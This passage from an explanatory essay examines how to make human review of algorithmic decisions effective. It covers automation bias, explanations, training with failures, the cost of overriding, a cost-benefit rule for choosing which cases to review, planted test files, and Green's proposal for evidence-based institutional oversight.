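Forcing officers to wait or to decide first also takes time. A 30-second wait adds about eight hours to 1,000 files. Deciding first takes longer, because the officer has to do the whole job without the software's help. But it gives the bank a record of how often she changed her mind after seeing the software's answer, which the EDPS suggests using to detect automation bias.

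Later results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse, and mentions that constant alerts fatigue doctors. Officers who see the same prompt hundreds of times probably stop thinking about it.

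Designers can also leave out the recommendation and have the software present evidence for and against each possible answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared the two approaches over 20 decisions per person. Recommendations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but led them to act on less evidence.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. If software refuses a loan because of a default in March, an officer can look up the default. If the explanation is instead that the applicant's income took 12 points off her score and her job history took off seven, the officer has nothing to compare those numbers with.

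A clear explanation of a wrong answer can do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In another experiment, cited in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, clinicians diagnosed less accurately when they used a systematically biased model, and explanations did not fully offset the effect. *Who Does What?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate how often a language model is right.

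Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which answers need more attention. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version that displayed a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. People who saw it did no better than those who saw only the AI's explanation.

Physicians in a 2026 trial reasoned better when they were shown how reliable an AI's advice was likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate, serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence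 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested these cues together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three other machines, so it is useful only if their mistakes differ from the first machine's. If all four make the same mistake, a green light could make the doctor less careful. The extra ratings should cost much less than a doctor's time.

### Training with failures

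The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may encourage firms to rely on training. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnose fictional patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose GPT-4o advice contained deliberate errors scored 14 points lower than those whose advice was sound. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced automation bias, but the course clearly didn't eliminate it.

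Older studies, which did not involve AI, had mixed results from teaching clinicians to notice their own reasoning errors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training helped mental-health professionals diagnose more accurately, and a study in which training in forcing strategies made no difference to medical students' errors.

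Practice with a system's failures may work better than lectures about bias. The EDPS cites research showing that people are less prone to automation bias if they have seen the system fail during training. But a course full of failures can teach officers to distrust a good system. A course with a realistic error rate would take too long. If the software errs in two files out of 100, an officer would have to read 500 files to see ten errors. Trainers therefore have to include more errors than the system normally makes and tell officers the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations about a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias.

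### The cost of disagreeing

A little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check an AI's readings of carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right number whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong numbers than those who didn't have to. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

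Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI before the experiment and found that these predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. An employer might therefore want to choose sceptical reviewers, and Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing people's susceptibility to bias before giving them a role. However, the sceptics in this experiment could find the right answer in the table, whereas a loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will repay, so a sceptical one may reject more good forecasts.

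Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with the software. The reasons give auditors something to examine, but having to write them makes agreeing the easier choice. Green notes that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which runs the child-welfare hotline described in the first section, has required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. The ICO's advice to log the reasons for each override has the same drawback.

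*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document their reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree. At a minute each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take about 17 hours, and officers might paste in the same sentence every time. A bank could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of files, after the officer has decided. The officer would then write only about 100 explanations but would have to be ready to defend every decision.

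Managers can undermine other efforts to make human review effective. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued.

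### Time and second reviewers

Reviewers with too many files may waste the time they have. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were participants' impressions, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

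Limiting each reviewer's workload gives them more time per case but requires more reviewers. If a bank adds a second reviewer to each file, it doubles the review hours, and whether this helps depends on how it combines the two opinions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes between having a second person check the first one's decision and having two people assess the case separately.

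Requiring two officers to agree before changing the software's output can reduce the number of errors even when either officer alone would increase it. Suppose a bank's software makes 100 errors in 1,000 files. Two officers review the files separately, and each corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of right outputs. One officer alone would fix 40 errors and introduce 45. If the officers' mistakes are independent and either can override the software, they fix 64 errors and introduce about 88. If the bank changes an output only when both object, they fix just 16 errors but introduce about two. In practice, both officers will tend to struggle with the same files, so the gain will be smaller.

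### Choosing which cases to review

Sending a reviewer fewer cases is a cheaper way to give her enough time for each. Suppose the software's output has a probability *p* of being wrong, any wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and a review costs *c*. If the output is wrong, the reviewer corrects it at her detection rate *d* and saves *L*. If it is right, she spoils it at her false override rate *f* and causes a loss of *L*. The bank should send the case to her only if

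pdL − (1 − p)fL > c

Suppose a bank's reviewer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of correct outputs to wrong ones. A wrong decision costs the bank €1,000, and a review costs €20. When an output has a 30% chance of being wrong, her corrections save €120 on average and her mistakes cost €35, so the bank gains €65 after paying for the review. When the chance is only 5%, her corrections save €20, which just covers the review, and her mistakes cost €47.50, so the bank loses €47.50 per review on average.

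Rearranging the rule gives the lowest error probability at which review is worthwhile:

p > (c/L + f) / (d + f)

The table applies this formula to a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors, at €20 a review.

| Loss from a wrong decision | She spoils 5% of right outputs | She spoils 1% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 56% | 51% |
| €1,000 | 16% | 7% |
| €10,000 | 12% | 3% |

Higher stakes justify more review, but only up to a point. If the officer turns 5% of correct outputs into errors, reviewing cases with an error probability below about 11% does harm, however serious the decision and even if the review is free. The bank can make reviewing those cases worthwhile only by improving her judgment. If wrongful refusals and bad loans cause different losses, it also needs a separate *L* for each.

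The rule fails when the software underestimates its chance of error. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 files a 5% chance of error, but the true chance is 30% for 200 of them, which come from people who recently moved from abroad. The rule sends none of the 1,000 to a person. Reviewing those 200 would have been worth €65 each, or €13,000 in total, but the bank can't identify them from the software's confidence scores.

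The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that automated systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their capabilities, and may not hand it to a person even when they detect uncertainty. A bank or agency can therefore add triggers for human review that don't depend on the system's confidence score. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim in which official records contradict the claimant's declared income.

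Reviewing a random sample of confident cases also helps, but slowly. If the bank samples 20 of the 1,000 files, about four will come from recent arrivals, with perhaps one error among them. The bank will need many months of samples to see the pattern, and by then many applicants will have received wrong refusals. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups and include more high-risk cases. Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply to every refusal the bank sends without a person's involvement.

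The rates *d* and *f* may also differ between cases. Officers may catch fewer errors in files that are difficult for the software, as underwriters at the American car-loan company seemed to. The bank should therefore measure both rates on the kinds of files it plans to send to officers.

### Planted errors and other measures

To measure those rates, a bank needs files with known answers. Airports have a method for this, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts fictional threats, such as weapons, into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught each one. A bank that planted loan files this way would need to include both wrong and right outputs, since an officer who rejected every output would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of errors.

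Planting files that contain errors may also keep officers alert. If the software errs in two files out of 100 and the bank plants two more errors, the officer sees errors twice as often. The rates at which she catches them then apply only while the planting continues. She also can't phone a fictional applicant, so planted files don't test what may be her greatest advantage over the software.

The bank needs a lot of planted files to judge one officer. Suppose she catches 20 of 50 planted errors and wrongly overrides 10 of 200 correct outputs. Her detection rate is probably between 27% and 54%, and her false override rate between 3% and 9%. If the software errs in 10% of cases, her detection rate must be more than nine times her false override rate for her to correct more errors than she introduces. The true ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 3 to 18, so the test doesn't show whether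 she helps. Pooling the results of 20 officers would show much more clearly whether the review process as a whole helps.

An auditor should combine several measures:

| Measure | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted or independently checked errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| False override rate | Files with outputs known to be right | Loan and bail forecasts often have no known answer |
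| Time per case | Time stamps | A slow officer may simply have left the file open |
| Reversals on appeal | Appeal records | Few people may appeal, or the appeal body may defer to the software too |
| Differences between groups | The first two rates, calculated for each group | Small groups give unreliable rates |

Planted files can make the comparison between groups more precise. The auditor can give officers copies of the same file, some with a Dutch-sounding name and others with a Moroccan-sounding name, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did with teachers. If officers correct the error more often in one version, and enough officers have seen each version to rule out chance, the name must be the reason.

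The override rate is easy to collect, but it is a poor measure of the quality of a review. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers may have corrected every error, or they may have missed every error and overridden only correct recommendations.

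A target for the override rate would make human review worse. An officer who has to override at least 5% of files can meet the target by changing outputs at random. In 1,000 files with 50 errors, 50 random overrides would fix two or three errors and spoil 47 or 48 correct outputs.

### Green's alternative: evidence before use

Green accepts that better design might improve human review but doubts it can solve the problem, partly because he thinks checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one unaided.

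Green proposes "institutional oversight" of important government algorithms, in two stages. The agency first has to write a report that justifies the algorithm and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It then has to publish the report, and may use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body approves. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

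In its report, the agency must first ask whether to use an algorithm for the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if the agency has tested it for the task and opened it to inspection. The tests must be stricter when more is at stake.

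People should decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

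The agency then has to test people and the algorithm together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing practitioners. After launch, the agency should keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. In a 2022 survey of oversight policies, Green found none that required testing people and algorithms together before use.

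Testing a system on the public first could lead an agency to reject one that trained staff would use well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers with little stake in the task. Green says an agency could test only practitioners, which would avoid this problem but cost more.

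Proving an improvement is also hard. Even the Dane County bail trial may have been too small to detect an important effect. A small town could hardly run a larger trial, so it might have to give up an algorithm that would have helped. Agencies could share the cost by testing the same product together, but Green notes that staff respond to algorithms differently depending on how each office introduces them.

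The most serious objection to testing is that it delays useful systems. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than officials. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 150 of them wrong. If software with human review would cut that to 100, a year's delay leads to 600 avoidable wrong decisions. But if it would raise the number to 200, a year of untested use leads to 600 extra wrong decisions, which the agency may never discover.

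If the two outcomes are equally likely, launching immediately has no average benefit in the first year, while a test shows the agency what to do in every later year. If the software has an 80% chance of helping, waiting a year leads to an average of 360 more wrong decisions. This weakens the case for waiting, but it may still be strong when mistakes are hard to undo, such as when someone goes to jail or loses their home.

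An agency could reduce the harm from delay by using the software for a randomly chosen half of its cases during the test. If the software works, half of the people benefit in the meantime, and the agency gets better evidence than a laboratory could provide. Under Green's proposal, such a pilot would still need public approval if it involved real decisions, because the people in it would bear the risk of an untested system.
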